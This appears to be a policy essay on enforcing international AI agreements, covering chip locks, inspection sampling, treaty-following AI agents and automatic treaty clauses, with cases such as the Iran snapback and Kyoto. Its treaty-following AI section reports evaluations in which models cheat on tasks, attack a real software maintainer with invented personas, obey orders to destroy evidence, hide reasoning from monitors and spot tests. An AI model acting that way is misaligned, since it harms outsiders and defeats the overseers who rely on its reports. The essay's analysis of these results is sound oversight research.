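If everyone's chips lock unless every approving state signs the next update, any one of those states can demand concessions by threatening not to sign. The threat is worse if that state has secretly found a way around its own locks, because it could then disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones. With three approvers, two could then keep the chips running. In an agreement between only the US and China, a majority would be both countries, so the proposal would not help unless one signature were enough.

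If one signature is enough to approve an update, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for chips in a hidden data centre. Those chips could not detect that a newer update existed. Devices could prove to outsiders which version they were running, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost and could not respond. Another possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a secure device that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting updates, though the details need more research. Adding a third approver that both governments could tolerate might be easier.

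#### The fallback ruleset

A device whose rules have expired could return to a permanent baseline ruleset, stricter than the normal rules, instead of stopping completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. Under it, a small enough group of chips could run anything, and some work that the approvers had once declared safe, such as running a particular tested model, could stay permitted permanently. Hospitals and banks could then keep using their AI systems during a diplomatic quarrel, and an approver's refusal to sign new rules would be a weaker threat.

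With a good baseline, the agreement might not need extensions. But a good baseline would be hard to build into early devices, and major states would probably not accept a fallback that kept them from frontier research indefinitely.

Another option is a ruleset that can only become looser. Governments might choose this after a serious accident, starting with a ban on all large computations and adding exceptions as they learned which were safe. Owners would install only the updates that loosened the rules, so they would not have to fear abusive new ones, but nobody could force them to fix a flaw in the original lock.

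None of these designs prevents a state from making new chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie accept this but argue that a state leaving an agreement this way would do so gradually, giving the others time to react. No single state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

### How the inspectors' job changes

A ruleset agreement replaces most questions about computations with questions about objects:

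| | Declared runs, no locks | Ruleset agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Known chips | Was each large run what the state declared? | Is each lock intact, with the current rules? |
| Other chips | Did any of them carry out an undeclared run? | Can anyone gather enough unlocked chips for a forbidden run? |
| When inspectors check | During or after every large run | At the factory, then at random |
| What they may learn | Facts about code, data and models | Where chips are and how factories make them |

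Chip locks could greatly reduce the work of inspecting known chips, because a state would have to tamper with many of them to finish a forbidden run quickly. Suppose that a state has to disable the locks on 10% of its chips to finish the run in three months. If inspectors pick chips at random and always recognise tampering, 29 inspections give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the state has 100,000 chips or a million. If the state tampers with only 1% of its chips, inspectors need about 300 inspections for the same chance, but the run takes two and a half years.

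This calculation assumes that tampering leaves physical evidence on each chip. A flaw in the devices' software might let a state unlock many chips at once, which physical inspections would not detect. That state could then use its chips freely while its rivals' chips remained locked, which is a large part of why Aarne and Petrie suspect that verification-only agreements would be more stable.

Inspectors who check locks do not need to see training code, but they do need to know who owns the chips and preferably where they are, which a military may want to hide. Aarne and Petrie think a ruleset agreement could in principle work without any registry, but only if devices were perfectly tamper-proof, the rules always blocked violations and unlocked chips were not a concern. They consider it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold when governments first came to rely on flexHEGs.

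### What inspectors would still have to check

The locks have to be genuine when they leave the factory. A rival government will worry about a hidden weakness in the design, or about a factory making a few devices differently. Harack and colleagues report that nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and that no known method can prove two chips identical. With flexHEGs, the AI chip need not be trustworthy, because the supervisor and the box around it do the checking. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each make one supervisor and have the device lock if the two supervisors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie give a rise in overhead from 5% to 10% as an example of a tolerable increase.

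They would also have inspectors watch production, send supervisor processors to randomly chosen testing sites, and take one finished device in every 1,000 for thorough examination. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). The chance would be about 10% for 100 compromised devices and over 99% for 5,000. If examiners recognised only half of the compromised devices they saw, the 63% would fall to 39%.

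Those odds are reasonable for a rule about large training runs, since cheating takes thousands of chips, but poor for protecting a model from theft. A single compromised device may be enough to copy the model, and the sample would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it. Catching a batch of 100 with 95% probability would require testing about 3% of all devices, 30 times as many as in the sample.

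#### Older and unregistered chips

Locks built into new chips would not affect chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

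An agreement would probably begin with a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' sales records. Owners could then send some chips back to have locks fitted, and inspectors would watch the rest for signs that someone was gathering them into large clusters. If every new chip came under the agreement's controls as soon as it left a monitored factory, a single search for hidden chips at the start would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips today because so few companies make the essential parts and machines.

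Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming graphics cards. Some are nearly as powerful as data-centre chips, but a government would find it hard to hide buying enough of them to train a frontier model. The exemption would leave small amounts of computing power outside the rules, which matters more if dangerous models can eventually be trained with little computing power.

#### Chips that a state reports missing

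Because chips do get lost and stolen, a government can falsely report some missing and send them to a secret data centre. Smuggling makes the excuse believable. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China.

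If a state cannot account for some of its chips under a verification-only agreement, the other parties can only ask for proof and, when none comes, decide whether to punish a state that may be innocent. Locks make it less important to know whether the chips were really lost, because a missing chip still blocks forbidden work. Parties could also refuse to renew the missing chips' licences, which would reassure everyone if the chips were lost and would harm the state only if it was cheating.

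Tamper evidence also fails for missing chips, because inspectors cannot examine their seals. A state could spend as long as it liked trying to break a missing chip's locks. Short licences would help if the part of the chip that checks them survived. Reducing genuine losses would also help, because a state that reported many missing chips when others reported almost none would look suspicious.

#### Rules that no chip can judge

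A supervisor processor can count calculations but cannot determine their purpose. A model that finds weaknesses in a computer system is equally useful for defending it and for attacking it, and the computation may be identical. Aarne and Petrie conclude that flexHEGs could not simply detect and block malicious use. They could block some categories of work, such as unauthorised large training runs or perhaps the processing of certain dangerous biological data, or allow only approved models with safeguards. A third party that supplied the missing context would gain a great deal of power over users. An AI model that could refuse unlawful tasks might cover some of the cases that a chip cannot.

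Safety rules are hard to enforce with chips for a similar reason. A chip could enforce a rule against deceptive models only if there were an automatic test for deception that a determined developer could not fool. Aarne and Petrie suggest combining the two types of agreement, so that chips block the most dangerous kinds of training and states share verifiable test results for other powerful models. Inspectors would still have to judge those results, much as they would without locks on the chips.

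### What exists in 2026

Some of the components for enforcement are already on the market. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Nvidia's H100 chips count their own calculations and data transfers. They also support confidential computing, which hides code and data even from the machine's operator and lets a remote user check what program is running. But Nvidia did not design that feature to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and Ansari judges the existing counters weak against hostile owners because firmware can access them. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around both built-in and add-on checks until research advances substantially.

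Nobody has a working version of the complete system. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and classifies on-chip metering, including the flexHEG design, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Nobody has built a neutral data centre that both the United States and China monitor. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that construction could begin immediately, but they knew of no public solution for securing such a centre against the most capable states.

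Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such locks, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme that began in December 2026 would therefore finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. The two estimates are compatible, since adding a device to existing chips avoids the wait for new ones. Baker and colleagues warn, however, that the strongest add-on devices would need redesigned hardware around the chip, and that some insecure chips may need replacing.

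Until the missing technology is available, the parties could make up for it with more access. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and visit data centres now, if governments let them in. The crudest form of enforcement, cutting the power, is also available. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once an agreement has gathered chips into monitored facilities, an operator can shut off a whole facility from one point, and inspectors can check that it stays off. This stops permitted work as well as forbidden work, so governments would want to keep it for the worst cases.

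*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the hard part of building enforcement into chips is persuading chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and TSMC to take part before any government requires them to, so engineering may not be the main obstacle. In March 2026 a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced chips and study further safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable, the bill is meant to keep American chips from adversaries such as China. A location check that Washington designed for that purpose could give engineers useful experience, but Beijing would probably not accept it as a neutral way to enforce an agreement.

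Ansari also argues against waiting. Locks are feasible now because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but that concentration may last only about as long as it would take to develop and deploy the locks.

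## AI agents designed to obey the treaty

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Unlike a chip, it takes instructions in ordinary language and can at least consider whether a task is lawful. In *Treaty-Following AI*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that governments use this ability to bind themselves. The parties to an agreement would deploy only agents that follow their government's instructions loyally but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty.

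The proposal extends law-following AI, an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues developed for domestic law. Under their scheme, an agent should reject illegal actions even when they would serve the people it works for (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). Maas and Olasunkanmi fear a "henchman" agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to the law. A human official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution after a change of government, but a henchman agent would do none of these things. It might also break a treaty for its government's benefit without orders, and foreign governments could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered it to. Even a government that meant to comply would then struggle to prove it.

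### How an agent would reach a decision

While working, the agent would have access to the treaty's full text, the parties' later agreements, and any rulings on disputed points. In the simplest version, before accepting a goal or taking a step, it would consider the law in its chain of thought, the notes a reasoning model writes while solving a problem.

Suppose the reference agreement requires each party to declare any training run above 100 units of computation before it starts. An official at a national laboratory tells an agent to start a run of 130 units and leave it out of the next declaration. The agent estimates the size of the run, finds the clause and refuses. It may suggest a lawful alternative, such as filing the declaration first or cutting the run to 100 units.

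The official then asks for four runs of 40 units each, which engineers will later combine into one model. If the treaty does not define "a training run", the agent has to work out whether the four runs count as one. Treaties are usually interpreted under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. A preamble about preventing the unmonitored development of powerful models would favour counting the four runs together. The agent would also look at how the parties had applied the clause before and, if still in doubt, at the rulings of any tribunal attached to the treaty. Finally, it would estimate the chance that the order breaches the treaty and refuse if this exceeded the legal risk the parties have agreed to accept. For example, it would refuse if the estimate were 70% and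 the limit 5%.

Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that each agent in a team may judge its own part lawful and attribute the breach to the others. If the official gave each 40-unit run to a different agent, they might all find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the agents would need to know about one another's work, perhaps from a shared register of jobs, but a government might not want such a register to exist.

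The process ends when the agent refuses. The agent does not inform the other government, so the official can reword the order or take it to another agent or an engineer.

### Who settles disputed readings

The Vienna Convention's rules apply by default, but the parties could write their own and appoint a tribunal to make final rulings. The tribunal could rule on real incidents and on hypothetical ones, such as the four runs, so that agents would have precedents before such cases arose. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that governments might withdraw if the tribunal's rulings departed too far from what they had intended.

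A single agent might make tens of thousands of decisions a year, so a tribunal could review only a tiny fraction of them. When a clause has several defensible readings, a government's lawyers often choose the one that suits their client, and Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that never do the same. American agents might then allow a split training run that Chinese agents would refuse, or the reverse. An agent might even conclude that the treaty binds only states, not software. The parties could prevent this by naming the agents the treaty covers and accepting responsibility for what those agents do. Maas and Olasunkanmi think the existing law of state responsibility could accommodate this without making AI agents legal persons.

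A party could also tamper with the evidence that agents consult. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. They also cite later tests in which leading chatbots repeated false stories at least a third of the time. A government could flood the internet with false accounts of how states had applied a clause. Agents could ignore everything outside an authenticated archive, but the parties would have to agree on its contents and protect it.

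### The case for the proposal

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that agents designed to obey the treaty would ease the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors would need to know less about what each government told its agents to do, because the agents would refuse orders the treaty forbids. If the agents worked as intended, a military could keep its plans secret and still reassure its rivals.

The other argument is that treaty-following agents could make it harder for a government to break promises it later regrets. A state that lags in AI might accept limits on its own programme in return for a share of the leader's future gains, but it would worry that the leader would stop paying once it was too powerful to punish. If treaty-following agents ran the transfers, a later government could not simply order them to stop. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest this could make the commitment "nearly irrevocable".

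That claim seems too strong. The recipients would soon notice a missing payment, so verification is already easy, and any benefit would have to come from making the promise harder to break. The leader could still switch the agents off or replace them, and would lose much by doing so only if the agents did a great deal of work that nobody else could do. If engineers could retrain them in a week, the arrangement would delay a breach by about a week.

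The leader would also build new models every few months, and each generation would have to follow the treaty too. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having today's agents ensure this. However, the agents would need so much authority and access that most governments might refuse to grant it, and a badly behaved agent could use it to do a lot of harm.

### What inspectors would have to check instead

Inspectors would have to confirm that the agents in use were the ones designed to follow the treaty. They could check that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, matched those of an approved version, and that its standing instructions included the current treaty. The tamper-proof devices discussed for chip locks might do this without revealing the agent's tasks. Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that agents connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample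 of their legal judgements with those of an independent agent. But a legal judgement usually describes the act in question, so the server would learn some of what the government was doing, and an intelligence service would probably object to that.

A government could also run other agents in a hidden data centre, or through a company that was private in name only. Maas and Olasunkanmi think many states would struggle to hide data centres. This is more convincing for large sites than for small ones, because an agent that only writes code and starts jobs could run on far fewer chips than satellites can reliably spot. Some developers publish their models' weights, so a government could download a capable model and retrain it to obey government orders. This would be well within the abilities of the sophisticated, well-resourced states that Scher and Thiergart regard as the main threat to an AI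 agreement.

If AI agents won't help a government break a treaty, it could use people instead. A few engineers can start a training run, so treaty-following agents would add little to the reference agreement, and inspectors would still have to look for the run itself. The agents would matter more for a rule against something that takes a lot of AI labour, such as automating AI research. A government might need thousands of agents to break that rule, and replacing them with people would defeat the purpose. But a breach would take place inside the country's own networks, and Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that the other parties could take much longer to notice it there.

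### Whether agents keep to the rules

AI models already read law fairly well. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment where AI-written briefs, entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup moot court competition, received average to superior marks and sometimes nearly perfect ones, although the judges found their substantive analysis weak. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the proposal also assumes an agent can reflect on the law, reach a decision and then refuse. The 2026 evidence for this ability is much less encouraging.

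In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in which agents had to find hidden text in simulated computer systems without breaking the rules of the task. Every model sometimes broke the rules without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI regards these as minimum figures because its monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, which suggests that training matters more than capability.

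Later that month, AISI's agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI had switched off some safety filters, allowed internet access and misconfigured some of the tasks. It had also not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so a clear rule, such as a treaty clause, might have stopped them.

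Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the summary Mythos 5 had written of its own work just before it attacked a maintainer. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the agent continue in a simulation. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. They note that such an order would normally appear in the main instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

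The results of the seven-model comparison are a problem for treaty-following AI, which relies on an agent's legal judgement controlling its behaviour. Six of the models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for its conduct. Across the models, every clearly invalid justification that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack permissible. An agent that interpreted a treaty in this way would tend to conclude that whatever it needed to do was legal.

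None of these agents was acting on an illegal order. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested illegal orders using a fictional chief executive who told agents to destroy evidence of crimes, ten times for each model. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, Grok-4 obeyed half the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. This is a single scenario with older models, but it suggests that developers can train an agent to refuse an illegal order from its boss, and that a government could choose a model that would obey. Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. An agent that did this under a treaty would help inspectors a great deal, but few governments would willingly deploy one.

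A government could also reword an order that an agent had refused and try again. If the agent refused 99% of unlawful orders and the attempts were independent, an official who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting it to obey at least once. After 300 attempts the chance would be 95%. The other parties would therefore need a limit on repeated orders, or a record of refusals that inspectors could see.

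### Whether anyone could tell

Maas and Olasunkanmi doubted that the parties could rely on an agent's chain of thought to notice when it was misreading the treaty. They cite experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which models described the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it. They also cite research showing that developers who penalise bad intentions in a model's chain of thought can teach the model to hide them.

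AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. An agent with GPT-6 Astra's ability may also be able to settle a fair number of legal questions without leaving any reasoning to inspect.

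Reading the reasoning can even mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security exercise in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's violations. It missed 19% of them, and 51% when it could also read the other model's full chain of thought. Nobody has published the reason or the number of records, and in other tests the reasoning helped monitors. Still, a monitor that can be misled by a plausible excuse would be a poor judge of legal arguments.

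Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that negotiators could test the agents on many cases until both sides accepted their readings of the treaty, without understanding how the agents arrived at them. But agents increasingly notice tests. Exame reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions examined. Järviniemi and colleagues think such suspicion may partly explain why Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessors in their experiment. A good test score may therefore be weak evidence of what an agent would do outside a test.

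Maas and Olasunkanmi consider today's agents too brittle for a treaty of this kind and are writing about more capable ones. A government that wants to comply could use imperfect versions sooner to reduce accidental breaches by its own agents, without having to convince anyone else that they worked. To reassure a rival, it would need agents that behaved the same way whether or not they suspected a test, and a way to show that it was not using other agents.

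## Consequences that follow automatically from a breach, a refusal or an exit

Under an automatic clause, the parties attach a consequence to an event that both sides can recognise, such as a refused inspection, and the consequence takes effect unless somebody acts to stop it. This requires much less judgement than relying on a treaty-following agent, which has to decide whether each order is lawful, and nobody can yet be sure how it will decide.

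### The parts of an automatic clause

The trigger is the event that starts the process. It can be the breach itself, such as a training run above the threshold, or something that makes a breach possible, such as a monitoring camera that stops recording. The standard of proof is how sure anyone must be that the event happened. In some agreements one government's belief is enough, while in others a panel of experts must make a finding. The parties must also choose who applies the standard, which matters most when the accused government has a vote.

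Most of a clause's automatic force comes from its default, which is what happens if the decision-makers disagree or never meet. The UN Security Council normally imposes sanctions only by passing a resolution, which any of its five permanent members can veto. If sanctions instead return unless the Council passes a resolution to stop them, any permanent member can ensure they return by vetoing that resolution.

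An automatic consequence can also be physical. In the double encryption that Harack and colleagues describe, a finished model stays locked until the Verifier hands over its key. They point out that the Verifier could withhold the key while test results looked inconsistent. The Prover, having paid for the training, would want to clear up the doubts quickly. If the two sides never settled the matter, the Prover would have to train the model again.

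The last two parts are the penalty, which can be fixed or rise in steps, and the way back to good standing. Without a way back, a punished government has little reason to readmit inspectors.

### Punishing what is easy to see

A refused inspection is easier to prove than a secret training run. A clause that penalizes refusal therefore shifts the burden of proof from the Verifier to the Prover, which must show that it did not break the agreement or accept the penalty.

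Suppose that when a country hides a forbidden run, intelligence agencies identify the right building 30% of the time, and inspectors who get inside can prove what the machines were doing in only one case in five. If the penalty requires that proof, the chance of punishment is 6%. If failing to account for the machines is enough, the chance is 30%. A government that would gain 100 if it cheated unpunished and lose 900 if punished is deterred only when the chance of punishment is above 10%, so only the second rule would deter it.

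The penalty for refusing an inspection has to be at least as large as the penalty for the breach. If the penalty is 900 for a proven breach and 400 for a refusal, a guilty government will refuse and save 500. But even if both penalties are 900, an innocent government may refuse if it values the secrets in the building at more than that. Suppose inspectors ask to see 100 buildings, of which five hide a forbidden run. If all five guilty owners refuse, and so do 10% of the innocent ones, only about a third of the refusals come from guilty owners. If a less intrusive inspection brought innocent refusals down to 1%, guilty owners would account for 84% of refusals. Reversing the burden of proof therefore works best when an innocent state can clear itself without revealing much that it wants to keep secret.

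Harack and colleagues propose a rule for military computing that works in the same way. A sealed shipping-container data centre would have to return for reinspection after a set number of seconds without contact. Once both sides had inspected and sealed the container, the military could take it anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had tampered with it, through a military-run network that hid where the evidence came from. If the owner cut the connection, the Verifier would notice but would not know where to send inspectors, so the container would have to come to them.

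The effect then depends on how long a loss of contact is allowed. Suppose a military has 200 containers, and each loses contact for more than ten seconds about once a month but for more than an hour only once in five years. A ten-second limit would send containers back to the inspectors 2,400 times a year, and a one-hour limit only 40 times. The longer limit gives the owner more time to tamper, though the owner would have to defeat several independent alarms within the hour. Two separate links would allow a shorter limit, since two links that each failed 1% of the time, independently, would be down together for only 53 minutes a year.

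More contact could also reveal where the containers are. Harack and colleagues imagine a Verifier setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and locating each container from the time its sensors registered the event. They call the whole proposal highly speculative.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), inspectors can go at 12 hours' notice and the inspected state cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council (31 votes) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous or abusive. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

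One suspicious government can thus get inspectors into a building without proving anything. The host can still protect itself by covering sensitive equipment or limiting which rooms the inspectors enter, and it has up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them into the site. That delay is tolerable for chemicals, which leave residues, but it would be much too long for AI, because a government could wipe its machines in far less time. In 108 hours it could also complete half of the forbidden run in the earlier example if it used all its chips.

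The Chemical Weapons Convention's other consequences are not automatic. A refusal has no fixed penalty, and the Executive Council can only recommend measures or, in serious cases, turn to the UN. The process can be slow. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons its air force had used in attacks in March 2017. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights, including its vote.

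By 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members with suspicions have preferred private consultations and routine inspections, perhaps because a search that found nothing would seem to clear a guilty state and invite a request in return. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. No state has left the convention either, but it is hard to credit an unused procedure for that.

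### The snapback on Iran

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 used the reversed veto. Iran accepted close monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme, and Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted earlier UN sanctions. If a participant in the deal notified the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the relief in place. Otherwise the old sanctions would return. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so one Western member could bring back the sanctions over the objections of Russia and China.

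The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The snapback applied only to Iran, so the deal set no penalty for the American exit. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran at first kept complying, as inspectors confirmed, then cut back its compliance as the American sanctions tightened. From 2019 it openly exceeded the limits on enriched uranium. In February 2021 it ended the inspectors' short-notice access to undeclared sites, and in June 2022 it began removing 27 of their cameras.

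The snapback's drafting also caused a dispute. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant although it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the argument, and most governments ignored the attempt. An AI agreement would need to state whether a country that leaves can still use the agreement's clauses.

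Britain, France and Germany had the right to use the snapback but hesitated for years. They opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 and took it no further, because restoring all the sanctions would probably have ended what was left of the deal. Their right was due to expire on 18 October 2025. They notified the Council on 28 August, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June and Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with inspectors. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the relief won four of 15 votes, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

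The default therefore worked as its drafters intended, but every earlier step depended on a political choice, and the only penalty available was the largest one. The default also did little for verification. Iran's excess enrichment was openly known, so the Europeans had no trouble proving it. They needed access, which Iran used as a bargaining tool, reducing it in stages as its dispute with the West got worse. Days before the Council's vote, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had agreed on how inspections might resume. Iran abandoned that arrangement after the sanctions returned.

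A smaller penalty tied to access might have worked better. Everyone knew when the cameras came down, and a clause that withdrew, say, a tenth of the sanctions relief for each month without them would have given the Europeans a response short of ending the deal. But the American exit limited what any such clause could achieve, because it had already taken away much of what Iran had gained by complying.

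The restored sanctions also have no automatic end. Lifting them takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto, so the reversed veto now makes it harder for Iran to return to good standing. Wasil and colleagues point out that each country has to apply UN sanctions through its own laws. Russia and China refused to recognise that the sanctions had returned.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

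Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, most industrial countries had to limit their emissions between 2008 and 2012. For every tonne a country emitted above its allowance, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. It would also have to submit a plan for catching up and could no longer sell emission allowances. The penalty resembled a loan more than a fine, since the extra 30%, spread over five years, amounts to interest of a little over 5% a year.

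The Kyoto Protocol's deduction from a country's next allowance could work only if the country accepted another target. Countries negotiated their own allowances for the second period, so one expecting a deduction could ask for a bigger allowance or refuse a target altogether. Japan and Russia, for other reasons, announced that they would not take a second target. The members also never adopted the penalties as an amendment, which the protocol required before the penalties could be legally binding.

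Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were well above that target. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would leave, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars on allowances from abroad. The protocol required one year's notice, so the exit took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the period in which Canada was over its limit. The final accounting for that period did not finish until 2015.

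The penalty clause did not keep Canada in the Kyoto Protocol and may have given it another reason to withdraw, although a government that did not intend to meet its target might have left anyway. The countries that stayed all complied, some by buying allowances. Their compliance is weaker evidence that the penalty worked than it appears, because Canada, the country that would have tested it, had already withdrawn.

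One rule in the Kyoto Protocol made checking easier. To trade allowances, a country had to keep an adequate national inventory of its emissions, which outside experts reviewed. In April 2008 the protocol's enforcement panel found Greece's inventory system inadequate and suspended the country from trading. Greece repaired the system and was trading again by November. The panel did not have to show that Greece had emitted too much, only that its records were poor, which was easy to establish. The penalty was modest, and Greece could end it by fixing its records. An AI agreement could treat an incomplete register of chips in the same way.

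### North Korea and the right to leave

Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can withdraw on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised their supreme interests. They must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but nobody has to accept the explanation, and the treaty sets no penalty for leaving.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that its declared plutonium did not match their samples, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and on 12 March gave notice that it would leave the treaty. In April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement.

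The IAEA's standard inspection agreement already reverses the burden of proof. The board may report a state to the Security Council when inspectors cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, even if they have not found a bomb programme. This made verification much easier in 1993, because North Korea's refusal of inspection was enough for the board to report it. But the Security Council still had to choose a response, and it only called on North Korea to reconsider.

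North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it was leaving and that one more day's notice was enough because it had already served the other 89. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, through Resolution 1718, only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. Drafters could easily have closed the gap in the notice period by requiring it to restart after a suspension. A far more serious problem was that no fixed consequence applied during the 13 years between the first refusal of inspections and the first test.

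Even heavy consequences may not deter a state. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea. But North Korea is the only state that has left the NPT, which has about 190 members, so most governments have stayed for reasons unrelated to an exit penalty.

### Two draft AI treaties

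*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI able to outthink and destroy humanity. The text by Scher and colleagues is a later version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presented it in May 2026 as an example of what governments might sign. Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing.

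Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder agreement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It would let development above a compute threshold continue, supervised by national AI safety institutes, until those institutes found an unacceptable risk.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
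| Who approves a challenge inspection | A majority of a 15-member council | A council that starts as the US and China, by consensus | Not specified |
| Chips that inspectors cannot verify | Owners switch them off and inspectors confirm it | The same, with remote disabling as an option | No rule |
| After a finding | The council may demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force | The same | States pause the model's development |
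| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters | The same | No rule |

The strongest automatic element in the first two drafts is the rule on chips. If the monitoring body decides that it cannot tell what some chips are doing, they are switched off, and nobody has to show that their owner misused them. The book's draft also counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so a government could not remove chips from the count just by declaring them broken. Under the same draft, the parties would presume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so they would not have to prove intent, which would be very hard.

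Declared training runs have the opposite default. Under the book's draft, a state reports any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations beforehand, and the run is approved if the monitoring agency doesn't respond within 30 days. This prevents the agency from blocking lawful research by doing nothing. But the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, so a state in a hurry would have to appeal.

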